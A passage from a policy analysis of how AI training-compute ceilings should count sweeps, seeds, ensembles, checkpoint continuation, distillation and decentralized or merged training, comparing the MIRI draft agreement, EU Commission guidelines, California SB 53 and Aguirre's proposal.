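Counting the whole sweep does restrict them, and it gives teams a reason to use early stopping. Early stopping saves compute, but it also means that the rule limits the number of ideas a team can test less than the 3.2×10^21 figure suggests. The rule's weakness is that a team can choose where one sweep ends and the next begins. The team could divide its grid by learning rate into four sweeps of 16 settings, each using 8×10^20 FLOP, and all four would pass. The rule also lets the team run an early-stopped sweep and then a main run that depends on it, although the two together exceed the ceiling.

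Counting trials that select or feed another model closes that last gap, but the rule needs careful wording because a team could say that only the winning setting fed the main run, and count just its five trials, or 5×10^19 FLOP. The other 315 trials also helped select the winner, because the team identified the best setting by comparing it with the rest. Casper and colleagues' objection to leaving out discarded work applies to these trials too. Aguirre's exception for models discarded by a person would rarely cover early stopping or population-based training, because a program usually chooses what to discard.

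The larger problem with this rule is that a sweep does not count until the team that ran it uses the results in a main run. A team that publishes its sweep as a general finding about learning rates has done the kind of research a ceiling is meant to limit, but its count is zero. If the same team uses the finding for a main run six months later, its total jumps to 4×10^21, after the trials and any inspections are over. Another company could use the published settings without any of the sweep counting against it.

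In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues count "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters" as training runs, but they do not specify in Articles II to IV whether the compute used by the trials in a search is added together. It would be if the whole search is one training run, but not if each trial is a separate run. On the second reading the phrase adds little, because each trial would be a training run anyway. The draft also leaves "large-scale" undefined.

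The sweep of 64 settings uses 3.2×10^21 FLOP, which is below the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 however its trials are counted. The grid of 256 settings uses 1.28×10^22 FLOP in total. If each of its 1,280 trials is a separate experiment, none needs permission, but if the whole search is one experiment, the team needs approval before it starts. A mistake could be serious, because Article II presumes that unauthorized AI development beyond the Article IV limits is aimed at creating superintelligence.

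A workable rule would count the whole sweep, including discarded trials, even if no further model is trained. If the same team then trains a model with the winning settings, that run would be part of the same experiment. This would give sensible totals for all four rows of the table: 3.2×10^21, 4×10^21, 5×10^20 and 1.3×10^21. A team using early stopping should declare the most compute its search could use, because some early-stopping methods decide which trials to end while the search is running.

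### Seeds

If results vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of s, the average of n runs with different seeds has a standard error of s/√n. Using five seeds instead of one cuts the uncertainty by more than half, and halving it again would take 20 seeds. A team that runs only one seed cannot measure s.

A team that runs many settings once each can easily choose a lucky run, and the risk grows with the size of the sweep. If all 64 settings were equally good and the team ran each once, the best-looking one would appear about 2.3 standard deviations better than average by chance alone. With five seeds each, that apparent advantage would shrink to about one standard deviation.

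Researchers do repeat important runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used three seeds for every setting when they tested whether learning rates carry over between model sizes. Kim and colleagues found that their estimated loss limits differed by at most 0.02 across three seeds, which makes it easier to believe the 0.09 gap they found between two ways of using the same data.

If every seed counts in full, a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP allows 100 trials of 10^19 FLOP each. The team can test 100 settings once or 20 settings five times. Testing more settings gives it more chances of finding an improvement, and the only drawback is weaker evidence for each result. A rule-maker who wants to slow research might accept weaker evidence. But safety research under the same ceiling would also become less reliable, and a team that needs only a promising lead would lose less than one that needs to be sure.

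Teams can save compute by running extra seeds for only the best settings. Running all 64 settings once takes 6.4×10^20 FLOP. Running four more seeds for each of the best four settings adds 1.6×10^20, bringing the total to 8×10^20, which is under the ceiling. The first round is still noisy, so the team may drop a good setting early, but it gets a reliable comparison among the four that remain.

A limited exemption could remove much of the remaining penalty. The first run of each setting would count in full, and up to four repeats would not count if they differed only in the seed. The team would have to declare the repeats in advance and report all the results, and it could not pick the best of the five models to continue training. For the full sweep, the count would fall from 3.2×10^21 to 6.4×10^20. This is generous, since the team would get 320 trained models while counting only 64. Whether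 the exemption is safe depends mainly on what the team may do with the extra models.

### Ensembles

Five models that differ only in their seeds already form an ensemble. The simplest way to combine them is to average their scores for each possible next word. Each model makes some mistakes that the others don't, and averaging cancels part of them out. (Merging separately trained weights into a single model is a different technique, and it raises the questions of a split run.)

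*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) models an ensemble's gain over its average member as proportional to 1 − 1/S, where S is the number of members. So two members give half of the possible gain, five give 80% and eight give about 88%. Adding more models of the same size soon achieves very little, because averaging doesn't correct mistakes that all the members share.

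For a ceiling, the important comparison is between an ensemble and one larger model trained with the same compute. The evidence is mixed, partly because researchers have compared different things. Early work on image recognition favored ensembles. Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models*, found that ensembles could be more accurate than single models with fewer total FLOP, but they apparently counted the FLOP needed to run the models, not to train them. *Wisdom of Committees* (2020) found that single models did better when the compute budget was small, but that an ensemble often took much less compute to train than an equally accurate single model.

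Later results were less favorable to ensembles. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024), ensembles of neural networks performed about as well as a single larger network with the same total number of parameters. In the mathematical model in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), enlarging one model beats ensembling at a fixed compute budget whenever the larger model has both lower systematic error and less variation between seeds.

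Kim and colleagues found that ensembles clearly outperformed single models when the amount of text was fixed. An average of three 300-million-parameter models beat 3.43, the predicted limit for a single model of any size. The predicted limit for an ensemble with ever more members was 3.34, and tuning the members for use in an ensemble lowered it to 3.27. But the researchers deliberately ignored how much compute this took. They suggest training two 300-million-parameter models instead of one with 600 million, and the pair would take about twice as much compute if each model were trained for the number of passes through the text that they found best for its size. A team under a FLOP ceiling, by contrast, would have plenty of text and little compute.

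Ravanbakhsh and colleagues made the most relevant comparison for a ceiling because they matched total training compute. Training an ensemble of four models takes as much compute as training one model with twice the parameters of each member on twice as much text. Most of the ensembles they tested did worse than the larger model. The gap generally narrowed as the models grew, and if the trends continue, ensembles will eventually overtake the larger models. Some ensembles already did better on specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas, where the members disagree more.

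Ensembles therefore offer a partial way around a limit on single runs. A team could train five models of 8×10^20 FLOP each, all under the ceiling, for a total of 4×10^21 FLOP. The ensemble would probably perform somewhat worse than a single model trained with that total, but better than its average member. Because the gain from adding members levels off, the ceiling would still limit the performance the team could reach with members of that size.

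An ensemble can use less compute if its members share the early part of training. If five models separate halfway through, they use three times as much compute as one run instead of five times. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that members which branch from the same checkpoint disagree less, and their formula predicts that branching halfway loses about 63% of the disagreement that produces the ensemble's gain. A counting rule should add the shared half once, since the chips performed it only once, and add all five second halves.

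Running an ensemble of n models takes n times the compute of running one, but distillation removes most of the extra compute. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model on the outputs of an ensemble of eight models of the same size. This model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. It also beat the 3.43 limit they had predicted for a single model of any size trained directly on the text.

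An inspector who saw only that student's final training run would think it complied with the ceiling. Suppose eight teachers and the student each took 8×10^20 FLOP. Counted separately, each of the nine runs would fall under a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, but the whole experiment took 7.2×10^21 FLOP, not including the compute needed to generate the teachers' outputs.

A ceiling should therefore count the total compute used to train all members of an ensemble and any student trained on their outputs. The exemption for repeated seeds would also need a condition, or a team could declare five repeats, count one, and average the models afterwards. The simplest condition is that repeats lose the exemption if the team combines or distills them. This would be easier to enforce if the team had to delete all but one of the models after recording the results.

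## Counting training that continues from a checkpoint

In the optimizer project, the team trained a model for 8×10^20 FLOP, found that it was still improving, and continued from the last checkpoint for another 4×10^20 FLOP. Under the hypothetical ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, the second run is legal if it counts as 4×10^20 FLOP, but not if the first run's compute is included, which brings the total to 1.2×10^21.

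A marginal count includes only the computation that the new run adds, while a lineage count also includes all the earlier training that produced the checkpoint.

### What goes wrong with each count

A marginal count is easy to apply because an inspector needs to know only about the new run. But a team can split a long run into legs, each continuing from the last one's checkpoint. Under a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, ten legs of 9×10^20 FLOP would all pass, even though together they put 9×10^21 FLOP of training into one model, nine times the ceiling.

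Training in legs has almost no drawbacks for the team. A full checkpoint holds the optimizer's internal state and the run's place in the data as well as the parameters, so training resumes almost exactly as if it had not stopped. The team only has to plan the learning-rate schedule for the whole run at the start. Matching the 3×10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek-V3 took would require 3,334 legs. On 10,000 H100s at half their rated speed, each leg would last about three minutes and the whole sequence about a week.

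A lineage count closes this gap, because after a first leg of 9×10^20 FLOP, only 10^20 remains for all later training of that model. But it also forbids any further training of models that are already over the ceiling, even fine-tuning on a single example. By the 6 × P × D formula, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens took 8.4×10^22 FLOP, or 84 times the ceiling. Suppose a team wants to fine-tune it on 100,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, to see whether that weakens its refusals of dangerous requests. A lineage count forbids this, although the fine-tuning takes only 4.2×10^18 FLOP, less than half a percent of the ceiling. The team could run the same test on a small model of its own, but the result might not hold for the models that people use.

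The effect of a lineage count depends on how the ceiling compares with the compute used to train existing models. Aguirre's causal graph is a lineage count, since a fine-tuned model's total includes the compute of the model it started from, but his limit is 10^27 FLOP. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute puts gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, at about 5×10^24 FLOP, so a developer could add almost 200 times its original training compute before reaching Aguirre's limit. Under a research ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, the original training alone is 5,000 times the limit, so a lineage count would forbid any further training of the model.

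### Tracing ancestors and counting each run once

Whoever counts a lineage needs a procedure that gives the same answer every time. This one has three steps:

1. Record each run's own FLOP and its parents, meaning the checkpoints it started from.
2. Trace the parents, their parents, and so on, back to runs that started from random parameters.
3. Add up the FLOP of the run and all its ancestors, counting each run once.

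If c(s) is the compute of run s and A(r) is the set containing run r and all its ancestors, the lineage of r is the sum of c(s) over all runs s in A(r). Because A(r) is a set, each run in it is counted only once.

Suppose a team trains a trunk model for 8×10^20 FLOP, then starts five branches from its final checkpoint, each training on a different kind of text for 10^20 FLOP.

| What is added up | FLOP | Under a ceiling of 10^21 |
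|---|---|---|
| One branch, marginal count | 10^20 | passes |
| One branch, lineage count | 9×10^20 | passes |
| The whole tree: trunk and five branches | 1.3×10^21 | fails |
| The five lineages added together (wrong) | 4.5×10^21 | fails |

The last row counts the trunk five times, which adds 3.2×10^21 operations that no chip performed. An honest team could easily make this mistake by filling in a form for each model and adding up the totals.

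A branch's lineage is the training behind one model, and it stays at 9×10^20 FLOP whether the team makes five branches or 500. The tree is the compute behind the whole comparison, which reaches the ceiling exactly with two branches and exceeds it with a third. Since these branches differ only in their training text, they are in effect a sweep that starts from a checkpoint. A rule that adds up every trial in a sweep should therefore count the tree, with the trunk included once.

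The records also have to show where each branch left the trunk. If a branch starts from a checkpoint saved halfway through the trunk, its ancestry includes only the first half, and its lineage totals 5×10^20 FLOP. The simplest way to show this is to record the trunk as two runs of 4×10^20 FLOP each.

Teams sometimes average the parameters of separately trained branches into one model, which then has several parents. A program that adds up the compute in each parent's lineage will count the shared trunk once per parent. If the trunk took 8×10^20 FLOP and two branches took a total of 2×10^20 FLOP, the program would report 1.8×10^21 FLOP instead of the correct 10^21 FLOP.

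The records should list training runs rather than model names, because two model names can each appear in the other's ancestry. DeepSeek built R1 by further training the pre-trained version of V3, but the finished V3 had learned partly from an R1 model's outputs, as Casper and colleagues pointed out, so an inspector tracing names would go back and forth between the two without end. Runs happen in order, so tracing them always leads back to a first run.

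### How existing texts treat continued training

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues apply the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP to any further training on a model from before the agreement. A developer therefore can't get the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP by calling the next stage "more pre-training".

Their reason is that no authority can stop people from using a model they have already downloaded, but it can stop large modifications. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and their developers had released many of them openly. For gpt-oss-120B, the limit allows new training worth about 2% of the original. For an old model that took only 10^21 FLOP, it allows a hundred times the original, so the limit restricts large models far more than small ones. Oddly, someone who wants to improve a small old model may add 10^23 FLOP, but with approval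 could train a new one from scratch with ten times as much.

Articles II to IV of the draft have no clause for adding up successive runs, and the draft's language is ambiguous about whether to do so. A comment on Article II describes the thresholds in terms of "the total operations used to train an AI", which sounds like a count of all the training in a model's lineage. Article IV lets the coalition's technical body pause a run and later allow it to proceed, so a resumed run is evidently still the same run. But the limits apply to "any training run" or "any post-training run", and Scher and colleagues treat post-training as a new run even though it continues from a checkpoint.

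If each round of post-training counts separately, a developer could exceed the post-training limit by splitting the work into small rounds. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series of rounds above 10^22 FLOP, but smaller rounds need no approval. Eleven rounds of 9.5×10^21 FLOP on one old model add up to 1.045×10^23 FLOP, which is over the limit. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish them in about eleven weeks, based on the draft's estimate of the chips' speed.

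The European Commission treats continued training differently depending on who does it. If the original provider, or someone working for it, trains a model further, the Commission regards the result as the same model, whether the training happens before or after release. The provider has to estimate the cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins and monitor it for as long as the model exists. Smaller experimental runs before pre-training are not part of this lifecycle.

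If anyone else modifies a model using more than a third of the compute that trained the original, the Commission generally regards them as the provider of the modified model, with duties of their own. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others.

The same additional training can therefore have different consequences depending on who does it. Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and later adds 2×10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. The total of 1.1×10^25 FLOP crosses the systemic-risk threshold, so the company must notify the Commission. If an unrelated firm adds the same 2×10^24 FLOP instead, the addition is less than a third of the original compute, so the firm doesn't become a provider by this test.

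The European Commission's final guidelines kept the one-third figure from the 2025 consultation draft but changed what it is a third of. The draft used a third of a fixed threshold, or about 3×10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The final version uses a third of the original model's own compute. A comparison by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission* (2025), notes that the final text explicitly limits the test to outside modifiers. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same one-third test. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) mentions no change to the test, though it dates the guidelines to 2026 and the Commission published them in July 2025. The figure matters more now because the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

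The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a model on a given amount of new data takes compute in proportion to the model's size. A fixed number would catch a small change to a large model and miss a big change to a small one. A relative threshold makes sense for deciding who has to write documentation, which need only cover the modification. It would work badly as a ceiling, because the larger the model, the more training a team could add to it. A third of gpt-oss-120B's training compute is about 1.7×10^24 FLOP, more than the MIRI draft allows for any training run, while a third of the compute for a model trained with 10^21 FLOP is 3.3×10^20 FLOP. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and may revise it.

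California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, so successive training stages by the same developer add up. A developer that pre-trains a model with 9×10^25 FLOP and then does two rounds of reinforcement learning at 10^25 FLOP each reaches 1.1×10^26 FLOP, over the law's threshold of 10^26. The law is less clear about what a company must count when it fine-tunes another developer's model.

The table applies the four texts to an outside team that trains gpt-oss-120B further in three rounds of 5×10^22 FLOP each.

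| Text | Count after the third round (FLOP) | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 5×10^22 if rounds count separately, 1.5×10^23 if together | 10^23 | separately, each may go ahead with approval; together, the third round is illegal |
| European Commission | at most 1.5×10^23 | 1.7×10^24 | the team does not become a provider |
| California | at most 5.15×10^24 | 10^26 | the law's threshold is not reached |
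| Aguirre | 5.15×10^24 | 10^27 | passes |

Whether the rounds count together affects the result only under the MIRI draft, because only its limit is close to the amount of training a team might plausibly add.

### Crashes, warm starts and inherited data

Suppose the main run of 8×10^20 FLOP crashes after 4.8×10^20, and the team resumes from a checkpoint saved at 4.4×10^20. The team repeats 4×10^19 FLOP of work, so the chips perform 8.4×10^20 in total. The finished model's lineage total is 8×10^20, because the model doesn't descend from the work lost in the crash. An exception for crashed runs could also exempt the lost work.

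A restart must never begin a new count, or every crash would give the team a fresh allowance. Under a marginal count, an inspector would have to distinguish a restart from a deliberate new stage of training, which may depend on what the team intended. A lineage count has the practical advantage that it doesn't matter why the run stopped.

A warm start means beginning a new run from parameters that earlier training produced, even if the new run has a different purpose or design. For example, a team might copy the layers of a small trained model, called the parent, into a larger model and train the larger model from there. If the team copies only some of the layers, counting the whole parent once is cruder than counting a proportional share, but harder to exploit. A proportional share would reward a team for copying the most useful tenth of a model and discarding the rest. Copying only the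 settings, such as the learning rate, creates no parent.

Distillation breaks the chain of checkpoints because the student starts from random parameters. A team could exploit this to get around a ceiling of 10^21 FLOP. It could train a teacher for 9×10^20 FLOP, use 10^20 to generate text with it, and train a new student on that text for 6×10^20. A count based only on checkpoints gives the student 6×10^20 FLOP, which leaves room for another 4×10^20 of training. The student lacks some of the teacher's ability, but the team can repeat the process. If the records also list the teacher as a parent, the student's count is 1.6×10^21, which exceeds the ceiling.

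Training on text that an earlier model generated raises a milder form of the same problem. If a team generates the text for its own experiment, the team should record the generating model as a parent. If that model is already an ancestor, its training still counts only once. When the trunk model generates training text for its own branches, each branch's lineage increases only by the compute used to generate the text.

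Tracing needs a cutoff, though, because the public internet now contains a great deal of text written by AI models. Tracing every sentence to its source would make each new language model a descendant of nearly every popular chatbot. Aguirre's cutoff, a significant change by a person, would be hard to establish for billions of web pages. The Commission's exclusion of public synthetic data is easier to apply. A ceiling could copy it, as long as a team can't exclude text that it published itself. Otherwise a team could exclude its teacher model's outputs by posting them online and downloading them again.

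### Checkpoints that someone else trained

Choosing between the two counts is hardest when researchers continue from a checkpoint that someone else trained, as most do. If the earlier training never counts, two companies can pass a model back and forth, adding 9×10^20 FLOP each time, but if it always counts, almost no one can work on a large public model.

The rule could separate these cases by date. If a model starts from random parameters after the ceiling takes effect, the rule would count all training in its lineage, no matter who did it. If the model already existed, the rule would compare the total training since that date, across all rounds, with a lower limit. This keeps the MIRI draft's idea of a separate limit for older models, but developers could no longer stay under the limit by splitting training into rounds. Under the post-training limit, the third round on gpt-oss-120B would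 be illegal, because it would bring the total to 1.5×10^23 FLOP.

If a research ceiling of 10^21 FLOP kept the MIRI draft's ratio of ten to one, the limit for older models would be 10^20 FLOP. The fine-tuning test on the 7-billion-parameter model would use about 4% of that, so at most 23 such rounds in succession would fit under the limit. Separate tests that each start from the original download would not add to one another's lineage, but a team that ran them as one comparison would still have to count all the branches together.

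Counting FLOP by model lineage also settles some questions about who did the training. Many teams fine-tune a model through a company's online service and never hold its parameters. The Commission decides case by case who modified a model, and treats control over the parameters as an important factor. A lineage count includes the same added FLOP whoever controls the parameters, although the rule still has to name someone responsible for reporting it.

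One drawback of this arrangement is that nobody may train a new model any further, even slightly, once it has reached the ceiling. Developers who want others to adapt their models would have to stop short of the ceiling. Distillation from an older model is another weakness. The student starts after the date, so it gets the full 10^21 FLOP, while further training of the older model itself would be limited to 10^20. A drafter who thinks distillation passes on most of a teacher's ability should apply the lower limit to such students as well.

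The harder problem is that people often don't know a public model's history. Five people in turn may fine-tune and repost a popular open model before a research team downloads it, leaving no record of the compute they used. The Commission's fallback for unknown originals suggests that the rule could assume a fixed amount of compute for each undocumented step, say a fifth of the lower limit, unless the person who posted the model declares less. Five undocumented steps would use up the allowance, and the team would have to go back to an earlier version with a shorter or better-documented history.

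## Counting a run split into pieces or spread across sites

A team can spread a model's training over time, by continuing from a checkpoint, or across several sites at once. Suppose ten laboratories train one model together and each performs 2×10^20 FLOP. If the rule counts each site separately, every laboratory stays under the hypothetical ceiling of 10^21 FLOP, but the model has received 2×10^21 FLOP of training, twice the limit.

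Training a large model used to take thousands of chips in one building with very fast connections between them, so rule-makers could have ignored runs spread across sites. That is changing, as *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains. The paper distinguishes distributed training, in which one company links several of its own data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from decentralized training, in which many parties contribute computers and nobody is in overall charge. A counting rule has to deal with both, so "decentralized training" here covers any training of one model at separate sites that exchange updates only occasionally.

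### How distant sites train one model

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the data. After every step they exchange gradients, the numbers the optimizer uses to update each parameter, and all the copies change in the same way. A whole step can take less than a second inside a data center, but the exchange alone can take days over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) trained over a typical home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second. One exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

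Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, published a way to exchange much less. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training, and it works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a set number of steps, which can be as many as 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out the difference between the parameters it started with and the ones it has now.
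4. The sites send one another these differences and average them.
5. Every site applies the average to the starting copy, using a second optimizer that also takes earlier rounds into account. All the sites now hold the same model again, and the next round begins.

If θ is the shared model at the start of a round, θ_r is the copy at site r when the round ends, and there are R sites, then the new shared model is

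θ_new = θ − α × (1/R) × Σ (θ − θ_r)

where α sets how far the shared model moves. This leaves out the adjustment for earlier rounds. When α is 1, the new model is simply the average of the sites' parameters.

Exchanging once every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. Douillard and colleagues found that training across eight sites did as well as ordinary training on a widely used collection of web text. Epoch AI says the loss of quality is small but grows with the number of sites. It cites later research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase in sites divides it by another 1.5, the total divisor is about 1.6 for ten sites, 2.25 for 64 and 6 for 10,000.

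On that estimate, the ten laboratories' 2×10^21 FLOP would produce a model about as good as 1.3×10^21 FLOP would at a single site. Counting the operations that the chips performed, as for any other run, is the simpler rule. A developer might argue for counting only the lower figure, but the discount depends on the method, and someone would have to revise it whenever the method improved.

Sites can also send less data in each exchange. The sites that trained Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. Each value took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so a block of 4,096 values took 896 bits instead of the usual 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Each site kept a record of what it left out and added most of it to the next round. Because the sites exchanged updates once every 30 steps, total traffic was about 4,400 times less than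 if they had exchanged everything at every step.

### The largest runs so far

Companies have used these methods at sizes far above any plausible research ceiling. Lidin and colleagues describe their own run and two earlier ones, and *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced the compression method, gives the number of sites in theirs. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of a different design. The FLOP figures below come from the 6 × P × D formula.

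| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | up to 14 approved sites with 112 H100s in total |
| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | approved sites only |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | up to 20 sites at once, open to anyone with enough chips |
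| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer chips |

The smallest of these is 26 times the hypothetical ceiling and the largest is 480 times. All four fall between the MIRI draft's Monitored and Strict Thresholds.

The early models were weak for the compute they used. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores about 25%, INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, a smaller model from 2023 that took somewhat more compute, scored 41.7%. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, with a little more than half the compute, though it was behind on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison isn't controlled, since the models had different data and training recipes. Three years of improvements in both probably explain part of the result, so it shows that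 decentralized training can work at this size, but not how much quality it loses.

Pluralis-8B measures the losses more directly. In DiLoCo every site holds the whole model, but Avraham and colleagues divided theirs into seven consecutive stages and gave each contributor only one. Each batch of text passes through a computer at every stage and back again, and computers that hold the same stage occasionally average a small part of their parameters. Contributors could join or leave at any time, and over 40 days they joined 669 times and left 607 times. Per unit of computing capacity, the run processed 63% as many tokens as a central cluster of H100s would have. It used roughly 40 H100-equivalents, judging by the reported speed and efficiency.

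Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1's successors differently. For INTELLECT-2, it applied reinforcement learning to an existing 32-billion-parameter model, using more than 800 computers mainly to generate attempts at problems. It trained INTELLECT-3 in a central facility.

Epoch AI estimates that combining known compression methods could in theory allow a run with 64 times INTELLECT-1's compute, or about 4×10^24 FLOP, on similar connections. Finding enough computers is the harder problem. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.43×10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, a network would perform about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI also estimates that a network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin could train a model with about 3×10^27 FLOP.

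According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs overall. Epoch still expects decentralized runs to stay behind those of the leading developers for the rest of the decade. Growth may already have slowed, since Covenant-72B came more than a year after INTELLECT-1 and used only about eight times as much compute. But a research ceiling doesn't depend on the size of the leading developers' runs, and decentralized training passed 10^21 FLOP years ago.

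### Training parts separately and merging them

DiLoCo sites combine their work many times during a run, but sites can also wait until the end. In Branch-Train-Merge, published in 2022, a team trains one model on general text, makes several copies, and trains each copy on a different kind of text, such as medical papers or computer code, with no communication between them. The team can then average the copies' parameters to get a single model, unlike in an ensemble, where the members stay separate.

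The Allen Institute for AI's FlexOlmo (2025) merges separately trained parts into a mixture of experts, a model with many specialized sub-networks ("experts"), only some of which are active for each token. Each organization downloads the same public model, trains an expert on its private data, and contributes the expert to the combined model without sharing the data. An organization can later withdraw its expert.

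Other methods fall in between. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) presents one in which sites train different experts of the same model and exchange updates sparingly. Its models, with up to 9 billion parameters, matched models that the researchers trained centrally with similar data and compute.

Suppose a team trains a general model with 4×10^20 FLOP, makes eight copies, trains each with another 10^20 FLOP, and then merges them by averaging. Each copy has a lineage of 5×10^20 FLOP, half the ceiling, but the merged model has a lineage of 1.2×10^21 FLOP, counting the shared training once. The merge uses almost no compute, so an inspector who checked only the FLOP of each new job would not notice it. For a model with 400 million parameters, averaging eight copies takes about 3 billion operations, which an H100 could perform in a few millionths of a second.

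### What makes the pieces one experiment

A drafter could count the pieces as one experiment if they share a model, if the sites exchange updates, if someone later merges the results, or if one person or organization directs all the work. The table applies these four tests to the methods above and to three kinds of ordinary research. In independent replication, one laboratory repeats another's published experiment to check it. In federated learning, organizations such as hospitals train a common model without pooling their records. In ordinary collaboration, partners agree on a question, train their own models and compare results.

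| Case | Shared model | Exchanged updates | Later merge | Common direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | yes | yes | every round | usually |
| Pluralis-8B | yes, but nobody holds all of it | yes | none needed | yes |
| Branch-Train-Merge | only at the start | no | yes | usually |
| Independent replication | no | no | no | no |
| Federated learning | yes | yes | every round | usually |
| Ordinary collaboration | no | no | no | yes |

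A shared model seems the most natural test, but it is hard to define. If "shared" means that every site holds the same parameters, the rule would not cover Pluralis-8B, because no party had the complete set. If it means starting from the same checkpoint, the rule would count the work of thousands of strangers who fine-tune the same public model as one experiment. A drafter would have to say that the sites' work contributes to the same final model, which is a test of exchange or merging.

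A test based on exchanged updates is easier to define and fits all three kinds of ordinary research reasonably well. A laboratory replicating another's experiment receives a written method rather than updates, so each laboratory has its own count. If the original experiment and the replication each use 8×10^20 FLOP, both are legal. Adding them together would forbid the second laboratory from checking the first one's results, which would be bad even under a rule meant to slow research.

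Federated learning counts as one experiment under this test, and it should. Douillard and colleagues describe DiLoCo as a variant of federated averaging, the standard method in federated learning, so a technical definition is unlikely to include one and leave out the other. They differ mainly in why the data are in separate places. Federated projects can still fit under the ceiling when their sites are counted together. If ten hospitals each use 3×10^19 FLOP to train a model that reads X-rays, the total is 3×10^20, less than a third of the ceiling. A larger medical project could apply for an exception, as under the MIRI draft.

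A rule that refers only to "updates" could miss sites that exchange other things with the same effect. The computers in Pluralis-8B mostly passed along intermediate results from their stage of the model. In INTELLECT-2, volunteers received new versions of the model and sent back text of its attempts at tasks, which a smaller group of machines used to train it. Epoch AI reports that the network generating these attempts used four times as much compute as the training machines, so a rule that counted only the sites exchanging gradients would have recorded a fifth of the total.

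It would be better to count two sites as one experiment whenever the training software at one takes in parameters, updates, intermediate results or generated text from the other during the run. Sharing findings that people read and act on would not be enough, because then every laboratory that read the same paper would be part of one experiment.

The rule also has to cover models that are trained separately and merged later, since there is no clear boundary between merging and exchanging updates. Sites can average their models every step, every 500 steps or once at the end. A rule that counted regular exchanges but not a single final merge would need a minimum number of exchanges, and any number would be arbitrary.

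Merging raises a problem of timing. Suppose five groups each train an expert for 3×10^20 FLOP, with no plan to combine them, and publish the results. A sixth group then merges all five into a model trained with a total of 1.5×10^21 FLOP. The original groups could not have known this would happen, so it makes little sense to hold them responsible. The rule could count the full total against whoever merges the experts, and against the original groups only if they planned the merge. In a project like FlexOlmo, where participants train experts in order to combine them, they would declare one experiment at the start. If one participant later withdrew its expert, the total should stay the same, because the chips would still have performed the computation.

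The common-direction test covers work that the other tests miss. If four companies agree to each run a quarter of a sweep's settings, they exchange no parameters and merge nothing, but the sweep is the same as if one company had run it. However, most collaborations are also jointly directed. If two universities each used 6×10^20 FLOP to train models for a joint comparison of behavior in two languages, their total of 1.2×10^21 FLOP would exceed the ceiling. Several replications of the same result could also count together if a single funder pays for them. Whether they should depends on whether the limit applies to a run or to a whole project, so a drafter should keep this test separate from the technical ones.

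It is also harder to say who must report the total when a run has many contributors. A volunteer who lends a gaming computer for a weekend can't estimate the FLOP of the whole run. But even the most open of these runs had an organizer. Pluralis Research ran the service that admitted computers to its run and stored the checkpoints. Covenant AI designed its model and prepared the training data, although participants coordinated through a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, though some developers aim for it. For now, the rule could make the organizer responsible for the count and require contributors only to say which run they are helping.

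The organizer's total could still be too low. In each round of Covenant-72B's training, slightly more sites were active than the system used, so it discarded some updates. A count based on the tokens behind the final model may leave out the computation that produced those updates, but a count of all the computation the chips performed would include it.

### The hardware rule in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues has no clause in Articles II to IV that adds up the FLOP used at separate sites. A group could argue that the training at each site is its own run, since each is a process that optimizes an AI's parameters. The draft deals with this problem mainly by limiting hardware.

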